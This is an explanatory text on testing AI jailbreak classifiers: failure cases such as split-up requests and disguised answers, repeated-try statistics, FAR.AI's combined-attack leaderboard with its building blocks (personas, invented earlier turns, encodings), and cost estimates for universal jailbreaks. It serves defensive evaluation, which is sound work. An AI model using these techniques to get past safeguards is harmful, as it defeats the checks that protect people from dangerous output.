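| Assumption | Hypothesis about a miss | What it takes to check | Finding |
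|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stops as soon as the classifier flags it. | Some text still reaches the user after the flag. | Reading the logs of a few blocked answers | True at first. A bug let through up to 128 more tokens. |
| New attacks resemble the ones in the training data. | Unfamiliar disguises get through. | An automated run of attacks kept out of training | Mostly false. An improved version blocked over 95% of them. |
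| A harmful request is recognisable before the model starts work on it. | The classifier misses a request whose meaning appears only once the model has processed it. | Skilled testers and many hours | True |
| A harmful answer is recognisable alone, or the request gives the disguise away. | The classifiers miss an answer that makes sense only beside its request. | Skilled testers and many hours | True |

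The first row concerns a bug unrelated to machine learning. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the company traced it to this bug. Checking for such bugs takes an afternoon and should come before paying for expert attackers.

The last two rows are the kinds of missed attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In what they call reconstruction attacks, the attacker spreads a harmful request through a longer text in pieces that look harmless, and the model puts them together. The input classifier has to judge the text before the model does this. In output obfuscation attacks, the model words its answer to look harmless, as when "gravel" replaced "mustard seed".

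Both misses happened because neither classifier could compare the request with the answer. More training on the same kinds of example might have made such misses less common, but it couldn't have let either classifier use text it didn't receive.

The fix was the exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. It helps with requests split into pieces as well as coded answers, because the model tends to reassemble the pieces in ways that look like ciphers the classifier already detects. Cunningham and colleagues needed no new training method and simply had their standard input classifier read the answers as well. Red-teamers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query.

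The wider view probably explains much of that improvement, but perhaps not all of it, because the exchange classifier was also a larger and more capable model than the output classifier it replaced.

A repair brings assumptions of its own, so the testers have to draw up their list of hypotheses again. McKenzie and colleagues left exchange classifiers, which read the request and the answer together, out of their pipeline. They worried that a text crafted to fool the input classifier might also fool an exchange classifier, since both read the attacker's words directly. An attacker can influence an output-only classifier only through the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that the exchange classifier is still the better choice, but McKenzie and colleagues' worry belongs at the top of the new list.

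A tester should also check Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. This may be true of most attackers, but McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which attackers disguised activations from a monitor.

### Low success rates and repeated tries

Anthropic's automated test of its first system gave an attack success rate of 4.4%. That sounds safe, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

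1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 0.044, an attacker has a 36% chance of at least one success in ten tries and needs sixteen for a better-than-even chance. Fifty tries, which a script can send in a few minutes, raise the chance to about 89%.

However, real tries aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and the 4.4% is an average over many prompts. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, more than 30 reports contained a useful answer to the easiest of the ten target questions, but only four contained one to the hardest. In the extreme case where 4.4% of requests succeeded every time and the rest never did, fifty tries at the same request would succeed no more often than one.

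Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula for the cases in between. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large n, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

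1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · n^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, and the total climbs slowly.

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 8.7, which makes the average chance 4.4%. Fifty tries then succeed on about 54% of requests instead of 89%, and even a thousand succeed on only about 85%.

Measurements on a real model show the same slowing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The simple formula is therefore nearly right for ten tries but much too high for a hundred, although 63% is still a high success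 rate.

The spread also affects comparisons between attacks. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that did worse on a single try had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. Their method used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

Predictions for far more tries than were tested are doubtful, because they depend on the hardest requests, which the test measures least well. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow rise in the average success rate to a tail of very hard problems, each of which still follows the independent-tries curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) adds that even in a set of 400 prompts, a handful of the hardest determine the far end of the curve. A developer with eight target questions has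 too little data to extrapolate at all.

All of these formulas assume that the attacker learns nothing between tries. An adaptive attacker does learn, so even the 89% could be too low. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack failed almost completely at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and improved very quickly.

### What account bans change

Bans slow down repeated attempts. Suppose a company closes an account after five blocked attempts, and a replacement takes three hours to obtain. At 4.4% per independent try, an attacker has a 20% chance of success with one account. Fifty tries require ten accounts, and obtaining the nine replacements takes 27 hours. The attacker's overall chance of success is still 89%, but the attack now takes several days of tedious work instead of a few minutes, and many people would give up.

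A rule that bans accounts for repeated flags can't be too strict, because harmless users get flagged too. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 10,000 harmless messages a year can expect five false flags. If flags never expired, the rule would eventually ban the heaviest users, and it would ban virologists much sooner because their legitimate questions are more likely to be flagged. If the count resets every week, an attacker can avoid a ban by spreading attempts over several weeks.

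Account bans also don't protect a classifier that anyone can download, because an attacker can practise on a private copy and approach the real system only with an attack that already works. Testers of such a classifier should not count bans as a defence.

### The objection that unlimited attackers are unrealistic

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power. A developer might fairly object that nobody with those resources is trying to get the mustard recipe. Although Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume a well-informed attacker, they agree that the attacker needs reasonable limits. In their view, an attack that exceeds the limits a defence was designed for may be useful research, but it doesn't break the defence.

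Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to find out whether a defence works, and that if they limited the attacker, the result would also depend on how long the attacker is willing to keep trying. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with a good cipher, but a defence that can be broken with a day's use of rented processors isn't secure in that sense.

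The reply is sound but limited, and the paper's figures are more persuasive. Half of the successful searches against each filter in the table needed no more than 46 queries, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 or 200. Most home users could run that many, so an attacker didn't need unlimited computing power to beat these filters, whatever the paper assumes about it.

The objection is stronger for very large searches, such as the UK AI Security Institute's attack, which used 660,000 queries. But only the first attacker has to run the search, because a novice can copy a universal jailbreak once it is public. A claim that novices will fail therefore has to hold even when they can use published attacks.

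## Combining distinct attack mechanisms in an automated test

A published jailbreak often no longer works for a novice who copies it word for word, because AI companies patch the exact prompts that circulate. The idea behind a prompt is harder to patch, so Timm and colleagues built FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard around these ideas instead of exact prompts. They collected ideas from papers, code repositories, forums and chat groups, added a few of their own, and rewrote each one to fit any harmful request. A program then combined the ideas into new attacks and ran them on four companies' main models in July 2026. A developer can build the same kind of test for a single classifier.

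### What each building block tests

The test has 67 building blocks, which Timm and colleagues sort by the job they do in an attack.

Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. One shows the model a technical manual with gaps in a late chapter and has it fill them in. In the mustard example, this would be a cookbook with the mustard page missing. Core strategies test whether the classifier recognises a harmful request in any kind of document, even one that never asks a question.

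Twenty-one are augmentations, which add material around the request. They include personas, claims of authority, instructions not to refuse, and invented earlier turns in which the model has already given out banned recipes. They test the assumption that details an attacker can make up won't lower the classifier's score. This assumption is hard to satisfy because a good classifier should take honest context into account. A question about mustard seed looks more innocent if it comes from a botanist, but anyone can claim to be one.

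In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, compares many of these techniques to social engineering on a gullible person. He is not very surprised that they work on the main model, which learned from human conversations and can be persuaded. He is more surprised that they also work on separate classifiers, which were not trained to converse.

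Another 17 blocks are transformations, which change the form of the text, such as by encoding it or turning it into a picture. They test whether the classifier can read whatever the guarded model can read. A small classifier in front of a large model is at particular risk, since the large model may be able to decode text that the classifier can't.

The last six are follow-ups, which are fixed messages the program sends after the model's first reply. A follow-up such as a request for more detail contains nothing harmful, so it tests whether the classifier judges each new answer together with the earlier conversation.

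The blocks also act on different parts of the input. An attacker may be able to write to the system prompt (standing instructions that take priority over the user's), the message history, the current message, the descriptions and results of tools, and later turns. A classifier that reads only the current message will miss whatever the attacker puts elsewhere. The parts used in a test should match what the attacker in the test plan can write to. Someone using a phone app usually can't write the system prompt or invent a message history, while an API customer often can.

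Each variant has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. (Models often can't make sense of text that has gone through two transformations.) If every combination were valid, there would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

variants, where 18 and 7 include the option of having none. Timm and colleagues' validity rules reduce this to hundreds of millions. Most of that number comes from switching augmentations on and off, which alone gives 2²¹, or about two million, versions of each core strategy.

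### A random pool and an expert pool

Nobody can run hundreds of millions of variants, so Timm and colleagues ran two samples. For the random pool, a program divided 1,000 variants about equally among the core strategies and chose everything else at random. For the expert pool, one experienced red-teamer built 500 variants, also split equally among the core strategies, but picked the augmentations, transformations and follow-ups that tend to work in practice.

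The expert pool is much better at finding jailbreaks, but the random pool makes it easier to see why they work. Because its blocks are combined at random, a tester can compare the success rate of variants that contain a block with the rate of those that don't, as in a randomised trial. Timm and colleagues found that the five blocks the expert favoured most, relative to chance, all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out made almost no difference or lowered it. The expert pool doesn't allow this comparison because the red-teamer used the same favourite blocks with one core strategy after another.

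Random variants also partly protect a test against an expert's outdated experience. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that the strongest attack on an undefended model isn't always the strongest once an adaptive defence is in place. After a developer retrains a classifier, last year's best attacks may no longer be the most serious threat.

### Screening the variants in three stages

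Timm and colleagues prepared 360 harmful requests for the variants to carry, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little innocent use, without giving a purpose. The other half are less technical but openly state a harmful purpose. A variant must succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests to count as universal, so it can't qualify by working on only one of these halves.

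Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests and four models would take about 2.2 million attempts. Timm and colleagues instead used a funnel that treats each model and domain separately.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage takes 240,000 attempts, and only the combinations that pass it cost anything more.

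Eight requests make a crude screen, but it is easy to calculate how crude. If a variant succeeds on each request independently with probability p, it passes the first stage with probability

Σ C(8, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 4 to 8,

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of eight. A variant that truly works 75% of the time passes with a probability of 97%, so the screen throws away about one in 37 of the variants that just meet the final standard. A variant that works 20% of the time gets through with a probability of about 6%. It then has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding on half of the 24 requests in the second stage.

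The final stage eliminates far more borderline variants than the first. A variant with a true success rate of exactly 75% has a 56% chance of succeeding on at least 54 of 72 requests, while one with a true rate of 85% has a 99% chance. The automated judge also missed nearly a quarter of real successes, so the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

The calculation doesn't account for the risk that the eight requests in the funnel's first stage are unusually hard. Every variant faces the same eight, so the screen would then reject many good variants at once. A developer can check for this by running a random sample of the rejected variants on all 72 requests.

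The funnel also discards narrow attacks. If a variant reliably gets recipes for two of the eight banned condiments, it fails the first stage, even if one of those recipes matters most. Gleave thinks researchers may focus too much on universal jailbreaks for this reason, although he considers it much harder for an attacker to find a new jailbreak for every question.

### What the leaderboard found

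The random pool contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert pool was half the size but contained 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither pool contained any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The expert raised the success rate from 6% to 77% against Grok and from 2% to 46% against Gemini. Each core strategy had about 22 variants in the expert pool, so the 385 successes against Grok must come from at least 18 of the 23 core strategies. Grok's safeguards therefore failed on many kinds of document, though the weakness could still lie in a few augmentations, since the expert reused the same ones so often.

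The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, whereas most of the random ones worked in only one. Both pools showed largely the same domains to be weak, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. A random pool, which needs no expert, may therefore be enough to show a developer where a system is weak, but it is a bad guide to how weak the system is against an experienced attacker.

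An automated test that combines attacks needs a baseline run without them. When Timm and colleagues asked each of 180 technical questions plainly ten times, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 questions, seven of them radiological or nuclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on one question, and Fable 5 did so on none. No model helped with any request that stated a harmful purpose. Under attack, however, the openly malicious requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

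The baseline run also recorded how often a safeguard in front of the model blocked a plain request. The table lists these rates, averaged over the two halves of the request set, next to the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: plain requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: plain requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
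| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | None found | 99% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both models resisted random search in biology, the only domain where most plain requests to them were blocked up front. This suggests that input classifiers made the difference, but other results in the table don't fit. Grok's safeguards blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was the domain that took the fewest resources to break. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no blocks on plain chemical requests, yet the attacks found no universal jailbreak there, so some other layer must have stopped them. Fable 5's up-front block caught every plain request in every domain.

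A developer who runs the same variants can read the logs to see which layer stopped each one, which FAR.AI can't do from outside.

Gleave gives two reasons why biology is better protected. First, companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. Second, the line between harmful and harmless questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry. In chemistry, international treaties name the weapons agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

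Progress in biology didn't carry over to the other domains. The expert pool contained ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, it contained at least about as many for the newer model as for the older one.

### Whether combining techniques helps

Gleave says that most of the techniques fail alone and that FAR.AI's simple method works because it stacks them. This is likely in a system with several checks, because a technique that gets past one check may fail at another. Suppose writing a mustard request in odd capitals gets it past the classifier, but the model then refuses. Suppose also that a story about a chef persuades the model, but the classifier catches it. Each technique looks useless when tested alone, but combining them may get the recipe.

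Human red-teaming data from Sapienza University of Rome support combining attack mechanisms less strongly than one might expect. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 students spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (14%) succeeded. The researchers then labelled every technique in each conversation, using seven families based on how the technique works.

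Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for "data poisoning", in which the attacker plants misleading material or escalates gradually over the conversation. Plain requests succeeded 6.4% of the time. The most successful pair of techniques, prescribing how the answer opens and mixing legitimate goals with harmful ones, worked in 6 of 20 conversations. "Do Anything Now", a well-known type of prompt that combines a fictional frame with conflicting goals, worked in 7 of 22.

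Those rates of about 30% are far above average, but some techniques did about as well alone. Gradual escalation alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations, and short trigger phrases alone succeeded in 12 of 41. The samples are also small, and six successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. The students chose their own techniques and worked on different tasks, one of which was so easy that 48% of attempts succeeded. The dataset therefore can't be used to determine whether combining techniques helps.

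The target may explain the difference from Gleave's experience. Minerva's training and instructions protected it, but it apparently had no separate classifier, so an attacker had less need for a second technique to get past one.

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their list of techniques could improve a detector. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 66% without the list and 78% with it. Because all 91 conversations were attacks, the increase could mean either that GPT-5 got better at telling attacks from harmless conversations or that it became more likely to flag any conversation. Adding a list of attacks to a classifier's instructions therefore calls for measuring its false-positive rate again.

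### Estimating what a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's best-known figures are $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is the total Timm and colleagues spent on that model's random pool, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks in the pool. The implied totals are about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, so a developer could repeat a test of this size on a modest budget.

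FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither pool contained a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

The simple average also describes an odd kind of attacker, who buys jailbreaks in bulk. A real attacker needs only one but has to find it and check that it is reliable. For this case, Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker picks variants at random, screens each on eight requests, and runs a longer confirmation test on those that pass. The attacker stops at the first variant that passes both. The expected cost is

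cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

The first factor, c, is the average price of one attempt, and the term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per variant. Every variant gets eight attempts. Each variant that passes the screen, a share s of them, gets another 95, for a total of 103.

V is the number of variants in the pool. W is the sum of each variant's chance of passing both tests, so it is roughly the number of usable jailbreaks in the pool, and V / W is the number of variants the attacker has to try. R is at least 1 and increases the attacker's effort when the successful variants are near-duplicates.

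The figure of 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. Timm and colleagues wanted a test that would wrongly accept a variant with a true success rate of 75% at most 5% of the time, and would recognise one with a rate of 85% at least 80% of the time. The number of attempts needed is

[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%, while 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of attempts.

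Suppose an attempt to get a mustard recipe costs 10 cents and a tenth of the variants pass the screen. Each variant then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs $1.75. If W is 20 in a pool of 1,000, the attacker works through 50 variants and spends $87.50. If near-duplicates double the cost, the total is $175.

With the real data, the formula gives the costs in the table above, $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. An attacker who skips the screen and runs the full test on every variant would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied their other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed, but Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest.

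The ranking of domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain in the announcement, at $24 per jailbreak, but under the formula it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks are near-duplicates, which lower the simple average but not the formula's result. A developer deciding which domain to repair first shouldn't rely on either figure alone.

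For models where the test found no universal jailbreak, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In these cases, Timm and colleagues set W to about 3, the largest value that is still plausible after a run with no successes. They estimate from this that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

That bound is less reliable than the other figures. With a pool of 1,000 and W at 3, the attacker would work through about 334 variants. Running all 103 attempts on each would cost $14,200 at about 41 cents per attempt. An attacker who screens first would make only eight attempts on most variants, which would cut the total to roughly $1,100 at the same price. But the published bound is the same with and without the screen, and it is also the same for Grok in biology, although an attempt on Grok can't have cost more than about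 9 cents on average.

The bound is best read as a uniform label for "none found". FAR.AI compares it with the $58 average to conclude that costs differ more than a hundredfold. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly resisted these attacks much better, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Measuring effort in computation or hours

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in arithmetic operations, which, unlike dollar costs, don't change when a company changes its prices. The count covers all the computation an attack needs, including the target model's answers, any second model that rewrites the prompts, and the judge. The paper then plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request.

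They summarise each curve by the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests and by the average success rate over the range of computation used, divided by the maximum used. The second measure is higher for attacks that succeed with little computation.

They ran three kinds of attack on ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The first applies ready-made disguises at random, the second has another language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third uses the gradient to search for a string of text that makes the model comply. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. These are the success rates against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and against a version with extra safety training:

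| Attack | Ordinary model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made disguises | 86% | 83% |
| Rewriting by another model | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% |

The extra training helped against rewriting, made little difference to the ready-made disguises, and left the model much more vulnerable to gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while gradient search produces strings nobody would write. A developer who tested only with rewriting would have reported a clear improvement and missed the increased vulnerability to gradient search.

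Increasing model size also protected against some attacks far more than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests against the larger model as against the smaller one. Ready-made disguises needed less than three times as much, and within ten tries they still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model.

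Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender can succeed by making attacks require too many resources, even if it can't make them impossible. None of the attacks they measured came close to requiring that much. Their gradient searches took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. Their results are more useful for comparing attacks than for showing that attackers would give up.

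A single figure for the effort needed to attack a model can also hide the domain where the model is weakest. For the safety-trained Qwen model, getting help with cybercrime took about a fifth of the computation needed to get harassing content. FAR.AI's dollar figures have the same problem when they are averaged over domains, so a developer should report each domain separately.

Outsiders usually can't count the operations a commercial model performs because they don't know its size, but they can always count dollars. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies instead counts hours of attack effort, which include labour that the other two measures leave out. The time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, though testers eventually broke every system they tried. Hours are probably the best of the three measures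 for attacks that depend on skill, but they vary with the attacker.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

The leaderboard has no harmless requests, so it can't show how much a system with a perfect score hinders ordinary users. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that deals with this problem by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers. The index gives more weight to the refusals.

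The leaderboard's results also go out of date quickly. All four companies' models have changed since July, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has tested some of the newer ones with its own single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts because the rates measure how often a single attempt works, not whether one attack works across a domain.

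The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because of the cost. Even in the variants with follow-ups, the program sends the same follow-up whatever the model replies. Timm and colleagues therefore present their test as a minimum standard.

The leaderboard is least informative about the two models with perfect scores, because adaptive attacks matter most against robust systems. The UK institute's boundary-point attack broke earlier classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI with a few hundred dollars of queries. Given the attack's other requirements, this doesn't show that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would break as cheaply, but it does show that an adaptive attacker wouldn't necessarily have to spend $14,200. Gleave himself thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in weeks.

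He expects the most powerful attacks to combine the two approaches, using social engineering to get close to a working attack and then an automated search to make it reliable. A developer whose classifier passes the static test can follow the same order by starting an adaptive search from the variants that came closest to succeeding. Unlike an outside attacker, the developer can use the classifier's scores to find those variants, even if the classifier blocked every one.

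## Why several attack mechanisms are stronger evidence than one benchmark

Suppose two developers each report that their classifier catches 95% of attacks. One ran a public benchmark, a fixed set of attacks that anyone can download. The other ran attacks with several different mechanisms and reported the catch rate for each. The second developer has stronger evidence because an attacker will look for the mechanism that works best, many similar attacks may amount to a single observation, and the first developer may have trained the classifier on the benchmark. These arguments have limits, and a fixed benchmark is better for some jobs.

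### Attackers choose the weakest point

Suppose a mustard classifier catches 99%, 99%, 98%, 97% and 40% of the attempts that use each of five attack mechanisms. The average is 86.6%, which is the right figure for an attacker who picks a mechanism at random every time. But an attacker who knows about the fifth mechanism gets through 60% of the time.

Not knowing about it makes surprisingly little difference. If an attacker tries each mechanism once on the same request, and the tries are independent, all five fail with a probability of

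0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.40 ≈ 0.37.

The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of success within five tries, and will know afterwards which mechanism to use next time.

A benchmark's average also depends on its mix of attacks. If only 4% of the attacks use the fifth mechanism and the other four share the rest equally, the same classifier scores 96%. If none of them use it, the classifier scores 98%.

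In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found a gap of this kind in a real guardrail classifier. They placed seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak. They attacked each safeguard with 100 harmful requests and repeated the experiment three times. The first attack was a genetic search that puts framing sentences from a fixed pool of 30 in front of the request, keeps the combinations that work best and mixes them again. In the second, a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt.

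The genetic search succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model and 3% of the time against the classifier. None of the other six safeguards brought its success rate below 65%. A developer with only this result would have kept the classifier and considered it close to unbreakable. The rewriting attack got past the classifier 19% of the time, even though it used a median of 24 attempts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

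Out of 300 trials, the genetic search beat the classifier in nine and the rewriting attack beat it in 58. Both attacks succeeded in only three trials. Testing with the genetic search alone would have missed 55 of the 64 known failures.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to what each attack changes. The genetic search used framing sentences that the classifier recognised as a jailbreak attempt, while the rewriting attack made the request itself look harmless. The genetic search therefore tested whether the classifier could spot suspicious framing, and its 3% result did not show how the classifier would perform without that framing.

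They add that the classifier isn't useless, since 81% of the rewriting attempts still failed. But the classifier may account for few of those failures. By their figures, the rewriting attack succeeded about 22% of the time against the other safeguards, so most of the attempts would probably have failed without the classifier.

The lowest catch rate among many mechanisms is partly bad luck, so testers should confirm it before acting on it. Suppose a classifier's true catch rate is 90% for each of 20 mechanisms, and testers try each mechanism 20 times. There is a 59% chance that at least one mechanism will get through in a quarter or more of its tries. Retesting the worst few on new requests shows which of them expose real weaknesses.

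Testers also need to give every mechanism the same number of attempts and the same judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

### Similar attacks repeat one observation

If a classifier blocks a mustard request in Welsh, it will probably block the same request in slightly different Welsh, so the second test adds little. Timm and colleagues have a formula for this. When they estimate what a jailbreak costs, they discount near-duplicates by calculating an effective number of attacks,

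N = (Σw)² / (w′Rw).

Here w lists the weight of each attack, and R is a table of the overlap between every pair of attacks, with 1 for each attack paired with itself. The term w′Rw multiplies the two weights in each pair by the pair's overlap and adds up the results.

They measure the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number of distinct blocks across the two, leaving out any block that every attack contains. For example, a short story in Welsh and a short story in Welsh with an invented chef as narrator share two of three blocks, so their overlap is 0.67.

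With k attacks of equal weight and the same overlap ρ between every pair, the formula becomes

N = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Ten attacks with an overlap of 0.8 count as 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 independent attacks. With an overlap of 0.1, they count as 10 / 1.9, or about 5.3. Adding more attacks of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective count can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the overlap. A thousand variants with an overlap of 0.8 still count as only about 1.25.

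FAR.AI applies the formula to successful attacks. Each attack's weight is its chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation test, so failed attacks don't count. A developer whose classifier blocked every attack wants to know instead how many different attacks it withstood. Giving each blocked attack equal weight provides a rough answer, but this extension is not part of FAR.AI's method.

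The extension has some statistical justification. If R contains the correlations between the attacks' results instead of their shared blocks, and all the results have the same variance, the average of ten results is exactly as precise as the average of N independent ones. Shared blocks are only a proxy for those correlations, since two attacks that share no blocks may still fail for the same reason.

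Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how strongly attacks correlate in which requests they break. Two separate runs of the genetic search on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, at which ten runs count as about 1.5 independent ones. For the classifier, the correlation between the genetic search and the rewriting attack was only 0.07, at which ten attacks would count as about six. The 0.07 figure somewhat exaggerates the benefit of variety, since two attacks with very different success rates can't have a high correlation even if they exploit the same weakness.

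Variants of one attack can still add evidence. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two families of attack on small open models with 100 harmful requests. In the first, a second language model rewrites the request, using three templates and up to three rounds, for nine settings. In the second, which has 36 settings, the attacker teaches the target a cipher through examples and then uses it. The table compares the success rate of the best single setting with the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

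| Attack | Model | Best setting | All settings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| Cipher | Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% |
| Cipher | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% |
| Cipher | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% |

If a developer had fixed only the failures that the best setting found, between 18% and 33% of requests would still have been vulnerable to the other settings.

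The comparison isn't quite fair, because the best setting had one attempt at each request while all the settings together had nine or 36. Some of the gain probably comes from trying more often. With one round of rewriting on Mistral-7B, for example, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. Three independent attacks with those success rates would together cover 49% of requests, and the templates covered 48%. The templates may work on different requests, but it may also be that success on any request is largely a matter of chance, in which case running one template three times would have done nearly as well.

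The second explanation is plausible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests eventually produced an apparent success rate of 100% with a check that looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% with a stricter judge. Maple and colleagues could separate the two explanations by running the best setting as many times as all the settings combined.

Testers can use variants of a known mechanism to find out how many requests an attacker could get answered with it, but variants are a poor way to find out whether the classifier has a weakness that none of them exploit.

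### What no successes in a thousand tries can prove

A test in which every attack fails still leaves room for a success rate above zero. With a chance p of success on each independent try, n tries all fail with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that would make this result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Timm and colleagues use it to set their minimum costs for the models they couldn't jailbreak.

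No successes in 1,000 tries is therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%. FAR.AI's building blocks combine into more than 100 million variants. At a rate of 0.3%, more than 300,000 of them would work, and an attacker needs only one.

Even this bound holds only for the population the testers sampled, and only if they sampled at random. FAR.AI's 1,000 random variants included only about 43 for each core strategy. For any one strategy, no successes in 43 tries gives a bound of about 7%. If 5% of a strategy's variants worked, a sample of 43 would miss all of them 11% of the time.

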